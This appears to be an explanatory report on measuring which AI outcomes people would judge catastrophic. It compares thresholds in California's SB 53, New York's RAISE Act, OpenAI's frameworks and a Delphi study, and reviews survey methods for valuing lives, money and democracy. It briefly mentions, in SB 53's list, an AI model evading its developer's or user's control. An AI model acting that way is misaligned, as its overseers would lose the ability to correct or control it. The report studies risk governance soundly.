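# How to Find Out Which AI Outcomes People Would Judge Catastrophic

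## Why calling an AI outcome catastrophic takes a value judgement

Laws, company policies and academic studies on artificial intelligence (AI) often call some outcomes catastrophic. Typical examples are a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, a cyberattack that shuts down power grids, and an AI system that its developer can no longer control. In California, this label determines which dangers the developers of the largest AI models must assess and report to the state. It can also determine which models a company releases.

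To call an AI outcome catastrophic, somebody has to decide how much harm is enough, and compare harms of different kinds, such as deaths, injuries, lost money and the loss of elected government. How many deaths are as bad as a loss of $1 billion, or as the end of democracy, is a value judgement that no test of an AI system can settle. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have developed ways to learn people's value judgements by asking them questions and studying their choices, and researchers can apply the same methods to AI. The obvious people to study are the affected population, meaning everyone whose life an AI outcome would change, whether or not they use, build or regulate AI.

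### Definitions in law, in companies and in research

California became the first American state to place safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models when Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

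Further conditions narrow this down. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

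The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Developers must report harm that meets the definition within 15 days to California's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing the risks the definition covers.

The threshold for the number of people harmed changed while the bill was before the legislature. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July 2025, lists it as more than 100 people, alongside the same $1 billion threshold. That version also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so several smaller incidents could together have counted as a catastrophe. The enacted text counts each incident separately. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on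 updating the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law, with enforcement from 1 January 2027. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck found that the amended act and SB 53 define catastrophic risk identically.

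OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sets a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs which safeguards its new models need, focuses on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says the high threshold is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same economic threshold but gave no number for deaths and injuries, referring only to "many individuals".

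Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second threshold for catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two thresholds for harm to people differ by a factor of at least twenty.

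The highest threshold for deaths comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. The 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a scale with five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale describes each level for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy. Among other criteria, an outcome is catastrophic if it kills more than 1 million people, costs $100 billion or more, or amounts to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

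### What the limits imply about lives and money

If the two limits in SB 53's definition are equally bad, then 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion in damage, and one casualty is as bad as $20 million in damage ($1 billion ÷ 50). This is a trade-off rate, meaning how much of one harm people judge as bad as a given amount of another. The same division gives a trade-off rate for each of the other definitions.

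| Definition | Human limit | Money limit | Implied rate per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, and the RAISE Act | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | about $100 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

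The figure for OpenAI takes "thousands" as 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $100 billion, but the wording allows a wide range of rates. With 9,000 casualties and $200 billion, the rate is about $22 million per casualty, and with 2,000 casualties and $900 billion it is $450 million. Even so, the gap between OpenAI's definition and the Delphi scale is large. If we use 1,000 casualties and $100 billion, OpenAI's definition gives a casualty a thousand times as much weight relative to money as the Delphi scale does.

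The people who wrote these limits may not have meant them to be equivalent. A legislator may want the state to be told about any incident that is large for its kind, even if a large loss of property is not as bad as a large loss of life. Round numbers are also easier to agree on and enforce. SB 53's monetary limit covers only property damage, while OpenAI's covers economic damage in general, and both count serious injuries together with deaths.

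The word "or" also makes these definitions poor measures of badness. An incident that kills 49 people and destroys $999 million of property stays under both limits in SB 53, while one that hurts nobody and destroys $1.01 billion of property exceeds the property damage limit. Yet the first is worse unless a life is worth less than about $225,000 (the $11 million difference in damage divided by 49).

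The calculation still matters, because how the two limits compare determines which harms get attention, whatever the legislators intended. When California's legislature halved the human limit and left the money limit alone, it doubled the implied rate of dollars per casualty and brought incidents with 51 to 100 casualties under the law even if they did little financial damage.

The dollars-per-death rate implied by the Delphi scale changed for reasons unrelated to the worth of a life. Saeri and colleagues first set the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. After a pilot test, they raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year and because other work on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or more. With the limit for deaths at 1 million, this raised the implied rate from $10,000 to $100,000 per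 death. It also left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". The rate also varies between levels. The "substantial" level ends at 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty, while the "severe" level ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

Saeri and colleagues repeatedly express doubt that the harms they place at the same level of their scale are equally severe. For example, the top level includes both authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can dislodge, and more than 1 million deaths, but they say lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths. They adapted the scale from two existing frameworks because it was the best they could find, and they think fixing the problem would take a separate study of the scale.

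### How bad and how likely

The phrase "catastrophic risk" combines two separate questions, how bad an outcome would be if it happened (severity) and how likely it is to happen (probability). A judgement of severity expresses a value, while a judgement of probability expresses a belief that later events can support or undermine.

Saeri and colleagues mainly asked their experts for beliefs. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. The researchers had already made the value judgements when they set the levels, and they acknowledge that small changes to the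 descriptions defining those levels could move individual risks across the 10% mark.

Probability estimates are much lower when the threshold for catastrophe is much higher. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Estimates in that tournament ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. But any of these percentages is incomplete without the definition of catastrophe it is based on.

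The study's ranking of risks depends on another value judgement, that the five severity levels are equally far apart. The researchers number the levels 1 to 5 to compute each risk's mean severity. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of negligible harm has a mean severity of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A risk that is certain to cause minor harm, defined as injuries but no loss of life, scores 2.0. The second risk therefore ranks as more severe, even though the first carries a 20% chance of more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the chance of catastrophe separately.

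Expertise about AI helps people describe outcomes and estimate how likely they are. A specialist may know better than most people whether a model can help design a pathogen, how far an attack would spread and how many people it would probably kill. That knowledge does not settle whether those deaths would be worse than the end of elected government. Two specialists could agree on every fact about both outcomes and still rank them differently, and no further experiment on an AI system would resolve their disagreement. Some philosophers hold that such questions have correct answers. Even if they are right, training in machine learning does not equip a person to find those answers.

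Specialists' weighting of lives against liberty is no more authoritative than anybody else's. They may have thought longer than others about what it would be like to live through a loss of control, or under a government that no longer needs its citizens. That is a good reason to give other people the same information before asking for their judgement.

The scale may not even have captured what the experts themselves cared about. When Saeri and colleagues let all the experts pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI systems came 8th out of 24, but it came 20th by mean severity. The researchers suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or that the experts may have been weighing something the scale leaves out.

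### Whether anyone asked the public

Judging by their safety frameworks, the twelve AI companies that had published one by late 2025 had not asked the public how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company has a structured process for seeking public input into its risk tolerance (the most risk it is willing to accept), or takes guidance from regulators. Almost every company scored 0% on this criterion. Google DeepMind received 10%, for mentioning outside research and information that companies share through industry forums.

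Stelling and colleagues found that no company documents how it sets its risk tolerance or expresses that tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Some limits are still precise, such as the one set by Elon Musk's company xAI: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. By the division above, that is $10 million per death. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. The review covers only written commitments, so a company could have consulted the public without recording it in its framework. Outsiders would then have no way to see what the public answered or what difference the consultation made.

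Legislators have a better claim to speak for the public, since voters can remove them. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. But the bill was long and covered transparency reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the vote is very weak evidence of whether Californians think 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion in damage. Frontier models also affect people outside California.

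The Delphi study's experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from North America or Europe, and only two of those who gave a region were from Africa. The experts rated AI users as most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, along with members of the public who are affected by AI but don't necessarily use it. The researchers had tested the severity scale on six experts.

### The terms for measuring values

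The affected population includes many more people than those who deal with AI. If a cyberattack by an AI system takes down a hospital's computers, a patient whose operation is cancelled as a result belongs to that population, even if she has never used a chatbot.

For most purposes, what matters about a person is her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether welfare consists of getting what one prefers. For example, a gambler who prefers another night at the casino, and gets it, may be worse off as a result.

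Preferences are easier to observe than welfare, and researchers learn about them in two ways. A stated preference is one that a person reports in answer to a question, such as which of two accidents is worse. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a choice with real consequences. If a roofer leaves a safe job for a better-paid one on taller buildings, the move suggests how the roofer weighs money against danger. Economists use many such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. Researchers can ask about any outcome in a survey, but usually nothing depends on the answer. Job choices have real stakes, but their risks are small and familiar and do not include outcomes such as the end of democracy.

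Either kind of preference can be expressed in money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement or avoid a harm. For example, a household might pay at most $60 a year for a power grid that is safe from AI-run attacks. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a harm. If the grid were already safe and the operator proposed to drop the protection, the same household might want at least $200 a year. These amounts are invented, but the two measures are inherently different because people's wealth limits how much they can pay but not how much they can ask for.

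### Two outcomes to compare

Two hypothetical outcomes show why the choice of definition matters. In outcome D, an AI system causes 10,000 deaths but leaves institutions intact. In outcome L, an AI system causes no deaths but permanently ends elected government. How likely each outcome is does not matter for this comparison.

Under SB 53, D is a catastrophe, provided that the deaths come from one incident and the model did one of the three things on the law's list. L is not, whatever the model did, unless more than $1 billion of property goes with it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives the same result. Ten thousand deaths are "thousands", and the loss of elections counts only through the economic damage it does. (OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework does include manipulation that undermines democratic processes among its risks, with no amount of harm attached.)

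On the Delphi scale, the order is reversed and L is worse than D. D falls in the fourth level, "severe", which extends to 1 million deaths, while L, authoritarian lock-in, falls in the fifth. If only one country loses its elections, L could arguably belong in the fourth level, which also includes "authoritarian takeover". The two outcomes would then tie.

The definitions thus rank the two outcomes differently, without any dispute over facts about AI. An interviewer could ask someone in the affected population which outcome is worse. If she says L, the interviewer could raise the death toll in D to 100,000, then to a million, and so on until she finds the two equally bad. That toll is her trade-off rate between deaths and the loss of self-government. Saeri and colleagues' two candidate figures for that rate, 1 million and 100 million deaths, differ a hundredfold, and neither comes from the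 people who would have to live under the result.

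## Asking people: how surveys put values on outcomes

In the 1940s, economists began to propose surveys to value things that have no market price, and researchers now have several established methods. In each, they describe outcomes to people, record their stated preferences and compute how much one outcome matters relative to another. In the simplest method, an interviewer raises the death toll in outcome D until the respondent finds it as bad as outcome L.

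### Equivalence questions and the disability weights

In an equivalence question, the respondent compares two outcomes that affect different numbers of people, and the researcher looks for the numbers at which the respondent finds them equally good or bad. If someone thinks that preventing 5,000 cases of blindness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, one case of blindness counts as 0.2 of a death (1,000 ÷ 5,000). The answer gives the trade-off rate directly, so researchers don't need a statistical model. But the task is hard. Few people have weighed thousands of deaths against thousands of something else, answers can shift towards the first number the interviewer mentions, and some people refuse to name any number.

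The best-known use of equivalence questions is in the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury. The study adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health. This requires a disability weight for every condition, from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss as great as death). In the 1990s a small group of health professionals supplied the weights. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, asked the general public.

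Researchers interviewed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online. Most of the questions were paired comparisons, in which respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. A computer drew the pairs at random. From 379,492 answers, the researchers estimated how much the conditions differ in severity. The more respondents agreed on which person was healthier, the larger the estimated difference between the two conditions.

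Paired comparisons cannot show where death belongs on the scale, so one version of the web survey included equivalence questions about 30 of the conditions. Respondents compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent disease, and the researchers used the answers to fix the scale between 0 and 1. Complete hearing loss received a weight of 0.033, blindness 0.195 and acute schizophrenia 0.76. About five years of blindness count as much as one year of life lost.

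The results from each survey correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. This is strong evidence that people in very different societies put health problems in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how those problems compare with death, because only web respondents answered the equivalence questions, and 93% of the web sample had higher education. The comparison with death would matter most in a study of AI outcomes.

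The wording also affected what the weights mean. Salomon and colleagues asked who was healthier because they wanted to measure health rather than welfare. The weight for infertility was about 0.01, compared with 0.18 in the older set. Changes of method may explain part of the drop, but someone who wanted children and cannot have them may be healthy and still think her life has gone much worse. Researchers who study AI outcomes would also have to decide whether to ask what is worse for the respondent, for her country or for everyone.

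### Discrete choice experiments

Most people find it easier to choose between two options than to name a number. In a discrete choice experiment, which political scientists usually call a conjoint experiment, the respondent makes a series of such choices. All the options have the same features, called attributes, but differ in the level of each one. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes the usual format as a table with a column for each option and a row for each attribute. Brauner's survey software allows at most six attributes because respondents tire quickly beyond that. Researchers record each choice and vary the levels in a planned way so that they can separate the effects of the attributes.

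To get from choices to values, economists use the random utility model. It splits the utility of an option, meaning how much the respondent favours it, into a part that the attributes explain and a part that they don't:

U = V + ε, where V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is the level of an attribute, and each β is a coefficient for how much that attribute counts. The error term ε covers everything else, such as a misread row or a consideration missing from the table. The respondent picks the option with the highest U. If the error terms are independent and follow what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution, the probability that she picks option A over option B is given by the logit formula:

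P(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. The size of a single coefficient means little, because noisier answers shrink all of them together. Dividing one coefficient by another removes this effect and gives a trade-off rate.

Suppose researchers ran such an experiment on AI outcomes and obtained the following results. All the numbers are invented.

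| Attribute | Levels shown | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0; 10,000; 50,000; 100,000 | −0.04 per 1,000 deaths |
| Elected government | continues; ends permanently | −2.4 if it ends |
| One-off tax per household | $0; $100; $300; $600 | −0.005 per dollar |

Outcome D, with 10,000 deaths, has V = −0.04 × 10 = −0.4. Outcome L, the permanent end of elected government, has V = −2.4. If the tax is the same in both, the probability that a respondent prefers D is exp(−0.4) ÷ [exp(−0.4) + exp(−2.4)], or about 88%. Deaths alone would bring V down to −2.4 at 2.4 ÷ 0.04 = 60 thousand deaths, so these respondents treat the permanent end of elected government as being as bad as 60,000 deaths.

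Researchers can use the tax to express the same judgements in money. Avoiding 1,000 deaths is worth 0.04 ÷ 0.005 = $8 to a household, and avoiding L is worth $480. In a country of 100 million households, $8 per household comes to $800 million, or $800,000 per death. Researchers could then compare a figure like this with the $20 million per casualty that the two limits in California's SB 53 imply.

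The figure of 60,000 depends on respondents reading the whole table. Brauner warns that some people attend to one or two attributes and ignore the rest. If many respondents looked only at the row about elected government, the coefficient on deaths would shrink towards zero, and L would seem to equal far more deaths than anyone believes. The figure is also an average, so half the respondents might put L at 5,000 deaths while the other half would accept almost any number of deaths to keep elections. Versions of the model that let the coefficients differ between people can reveal such a split.

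### Standard gambles and the veil of uncertainty

Safety policies mostly change the probability of a disaster, so researchers may also want to know what risks people would accept. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between an outcome that is certain and a gamble that leads to something worse with probability p and to something better otherwise. The researcher lowers p until the respondent accepts. At the point where she cannot decide,

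U(certain) = p × U(worse) + (1 − p) × U(better)

Suppose death has a utility of 0 and the best life has a utility of 1. If a person finds a certain outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 1-in-10 risk of death and a 9-in-10 chance of the best life, then the certain outcome has a utility of 0.9 for her.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues gave such gambles to 300 people in the UK (*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, 2025). They described five lives, from A, someone with a job they love and many friends, down to E, someone who is lonely and too ill to work. In the personal version, respondents imagined a medical decision about their own life. The chance of the bad result started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps to 1 in a million.

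In a second version, the respondent took the role of a policymaker choosing between two policies. One gave everybody the same life, while the other made some people better off and others worse off, or dead. The policy would affect the respondent too, but she did not know whether she would gain or lose. Philosophers and economists use this idea, called a veil of uncertainty, to find out what people think is fair when they can't favour themselves.

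Most respondents answered the two versions differently. Someone who cared only about her own prospects would answer them alike, because a 1-in-10 chance of losing is the same for her whether it comes from a treatment or a policy. In gambles without death, 73% were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. The difference was larger when death was possible. Choosing for themselves, the median respondents would accept a 1-in-5 risk of death, but not a 1-in-2 risk, to move from life E to the somewhat better life D. Choosing as policymakers, they refused to impose a 1-in-10 risk for the same improvement but accepted a 1-in-100 risk. Neither aversion to risk nor aversion to inequality was related to respondents' political views.

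Some respondents refused every policy that involved deaths, even at 1 in a million. No formula can calculate their trade-off rate between deaths and a better life for others, because they have no finite rate.

Gambles also have a weakness, because people tend to treat very small probabilities as if they were larger. Cooper and colleagues used the answers to calculate what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual, unequal distribution, which averages 7.45 out of 10. Their four estimates were 0.46 to 1.76 points below that average, or 0.30 to 0.74 points below it after a typical correction for small probabilities. The correction is uncertain because nobody has measured how people weigh probabilities below 1 in 100. Many AI risks that people worry about may be in that range.

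### Contingent valuation and the Deepwater Horizon survey

In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for an outcome. Each respondent reads about a problem, a government programme that would solve it and the cost to her household, then votes for or against the programme. Researchers vary the cost at random between respondents. The method began in environmental economics but is now used well beyond it. *Willingness to pay for basic research* (2016), for example, applies it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

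One of the most expensive surveys of this kind followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when a BP well spilled an estimated 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. American law let the government claim compensation for damage to nature, including the loss to people who cared about the Gulf but would never visit it. Economists and survey researchers working for the government spent more than three years designing a questionnaire. Nearly 150 interviewers visited homes across the country between October 2013 and July 2014, and 3,656 people completed the survey.

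Respondents were told what the spill had damaged and that another would occur within 15 years. They then voted on whether to pay a one-off tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435 for a programme that would prevent the damage. Half read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The rest read a longer list that also included harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

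| Tax | Voted for, smaller set | Voted for, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

A yes vote at $135 shows that the programme is worth at least $135 to that household, but not how much more. The researchers therefore estimated a lower bound. A simple way is to count each household at the highest tax it would accept. For the larger set, 28.1% count as willing to pay $435, another 6.5% (34.6% minus 28.1%) as willing to pay $265, and so on down the column. The average is about $152, close to the published figure of $153. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives the survey's headline result of $17.2 billion.

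About four-fifths of that average comes from the 28.1% who voted yes at the highest tax, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they meant it. Even so, willingness to pay probably understates the loss, because the public already had a clean Gulf and the least it would have accepted as compensation for the spill may be much higher. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for natural resources. The settlement's details are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what effect the survey had.

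### Insensitivity to scope

If survey answers measure how bad an outcome is, they should change when the outcome becomes much bigger. In a well-known experiment from 1992, they hardly did. Researchers asked three groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. The first group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

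Economists call this insensitivity to scope. One explanation is that respondents picture a single bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel. The questionnaire may have contributed, because it also described the losses as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Respondents who went by the percentages had reason to think all three losses were small.

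The Deepwater Horizon survey did better. At every tax level, more people voted for the programme that prevented more injuries. But the lower bound rose by only 12.5%, from $136 to $153. We can't tell whether that increase is large enough, because the survey did not separately measure how much people care about dolphins and corals once they have paid to save marshes and birds.

For AI outcomes the problem could be severe, because the death tolls range from dozens to many millions. Suppose that people see each tenfold increase in deaths as an equal step, and that in a choice experiment each step lowers V by 0.8 (again an invented number). If the experiment estimates that losing elected government lowers V by 4.8, that loss equals six steps from one death, or 1 million deaths. If the true coefficient is −4.0, it equals five steps, or 100,000 deaths. Reducing the size of one coefficient by a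 sixth therefore changes the answer by a factor of ten. Researchers who want a usable rate would have to show respondents widely different death tolls and publish how responses changed between them.

### Whether the answers measure values at all

Economists have argued over these surveys since the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. A study for the state estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate, which counted only lost recreation, came to about $4 million. Exxon settled for roughly $3 billion, then held a conference to present research it had sponsored. That research concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable.

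The US government responded by appointing a panel under two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In its 1993 report for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the panel concluded that well-conducted studies could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point in court. It wanted researchers to interview people in person, ask them to vote yes or no on a stated cost, remind them of their budgets and what else they could buy, and let them decline to vote. If answers changed little with the scale of the outcome, the panel took that as a sign that the survey was unreliable.

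Nearly twenty years later, two economists took opposite sides in the same issue of a journal. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) concluded that the method was hopeless. He objected that people overstate what they would pay (hypothetical bias), that willingness to pay and willingness to accept differ too much, and that answers respond poorly to scope. He thought the scope problem was the hardest to fix and that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly". He wanted public decisions to give the surveys no weight until researchers solved these problems, and preferred to leave those decisions to expert trustees and the political process.

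Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, agreed that many surveys are poor but defended the good ones. He had led the Exxon Valdez study and worked on the Deepwater Horizon survey, so he was defending his own work. He pointed out that the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is similar in surveys and markets, and that economic theory predicts a large gap for goods nobody can buy individually. He also argued that leaving something out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing it at zero.

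Much of Carson's case depends on respondents believing that their answers have consequences. Suppose a woman would pay at most $100 for a programme and is asked to vote on it at a tax of $135. If her vote might influence the government, and the government can make her pay, voting yes could only leave her worse off. At a tax of $65, voting no could deprive her of a programme she wants at that price. She therefore does best to vote honestly, provided that this is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't affect later ones. The Deepwater Horizon team tried to convince respondents that their answers mattered by writing to households on Department of Commerce letterhead and explaining that the government had not yet decided.

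The argument gives a reason to expect honest answers, but it doesn't show that people have a settled value to report, and Hausman's main doubt was whether they do. In the Deepwater Horizon votes, support fell as the tax rose and grew with the list of injuries. This is evidence that people weren't simply inventing their answers, but it doesn't show that $153 is the right amount. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, arguing that the debate was still open.

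For AI, leaving the matter to the political process would still mean putting values on outcomes. Legislators and companies have already set limits that compare casualties with money, and a rough survey could at least show whether the public would weigh them at anywhere near the same rate. The condition about consequences is harder to meet. A government could credibly offer to protect the power grid from AI-run attacks for $60 per household, but it could not put outcome L to a vote. If it were true, researchers could instead tell respondents that lawmakers would use their answers to decide which incidents companies must report.

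### What researchers have asked about AI

There appears to be no published choice experiment in which people trade the benefits of AI against a stated risk of catastrophe, or deaths from AI against the loss of self-government. There also seems to be no contingent valuation survey of AI catastrophes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimate willingness to pay using economic models, not surveys.

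*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked members of the American public to choose repeatedly between fears and hopes about AI, then ranked each item by how often people picked it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to rate the impact of AI risks on a slider from negligible to catastrophic. A ranking does not show how many deaths separate two neighbouring items, and a respondent can place two outcomes at the catastrophic end of a slider even if they think one is a thousand times worse. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask the experts in their Delphi study to trade one harm for another.

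*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports what is probably the largest choice experiment on AI policy, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either government or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two attributes. In China the difference was not statistically significant.

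Lundgren and Tallberg presented safety as a general aim, without a number of deaths or a probability of disaster, so their results can't show how much innovation people would give up for how much safety. It also matters whom researchers ask, because respondents with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everybody else.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* describes the registered design of a planned American experiment that would measure trade-offs more directly. The experiment would survey about 1,500 adults to find the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost at which they would support using AI in weapons or courts. It concerns whether to hand decisions to AI and does not compare catastrophes.

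Questions in an Australian survey of 933 people come closest to a standard gamble on AI catastrophe. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and the improved world a utility of 1, people who refuse that offer value the present world at more than 0.99. For them, losing the present world to catastrophe would be at least 99 times as bad as missing out on the improvements. This assumes that respondents took 1% literally. Some may have been refusing any risk of catastrophe, which researchers could test by repeating the question at 0.1% and 0.01%.

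## What people say about extinction and AI catastrophe

Few surveys about AI ask how bad a catastrophe would be, but psychologists have asked that about human extinction from any cause. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. People disagree about how much the loss of those generations matters compared with the deaths.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which step is worse, from peace to 99% dead or from 99% dead to extinction. He predicted that most people would choose the first, which kills 99 times as many people as the second. Parfit thought the second was worse, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time.

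Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison. Respondents ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make it more believable that humanity could recover. Respondents who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and extinction. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

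Each answer also limits the rate at which a person trades deaths against the loss of later generations. Suppose that every death counts equally, that the world has 8 billion people and that humanity fully recovers from the smaller catastrophe. The step from no catastrophe to 80% dead kills 6.4 billion people. The step from there to extinction kills the other 1.6 billion and removes everything that later generations would have had. The second step is worse only if losing those generations is worse than 4.8 billion deaths (6.4 billion minus 1.6 billion).

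With Parfit's figure of 99%, the limit would be 7.84 billion, so the change to 80% made it easier to agree with him. Some philosophers put the loss of future people far above either limit. Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people could live in the future. Even if each of them counted for only a millionth as much as someone alive today, losing them would be as bad as 10 billion deaths.

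### How much the description matters

Schubert and colleagues randomly divided 1,251 British respondents into five groups, and each group read a different description. They then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| What respondents read | Britain | United States |
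|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and humanity otherwise has a long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Without any prompting, most people answered as Parfit had predicted. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to test one explanation, that respondents think mainly of the victims. When the victims were animals, or when nobody died, more respondents put the greater weight on the final step. (In the American sample, the difference for sterility was small enough that it could be due to chance.)

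The reminder and the description of a very good future both raised the share, but for different reasons. The reminder was that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. Respondents could have worked that out themselves, so the outcomes were the same as in the unprompted version. Economists call this a frame, meaning a feature of the presentation that changes people's choices without changing the options. The description of a very good future changed the options, because extinction would now destroy a world without war, crime or depression.

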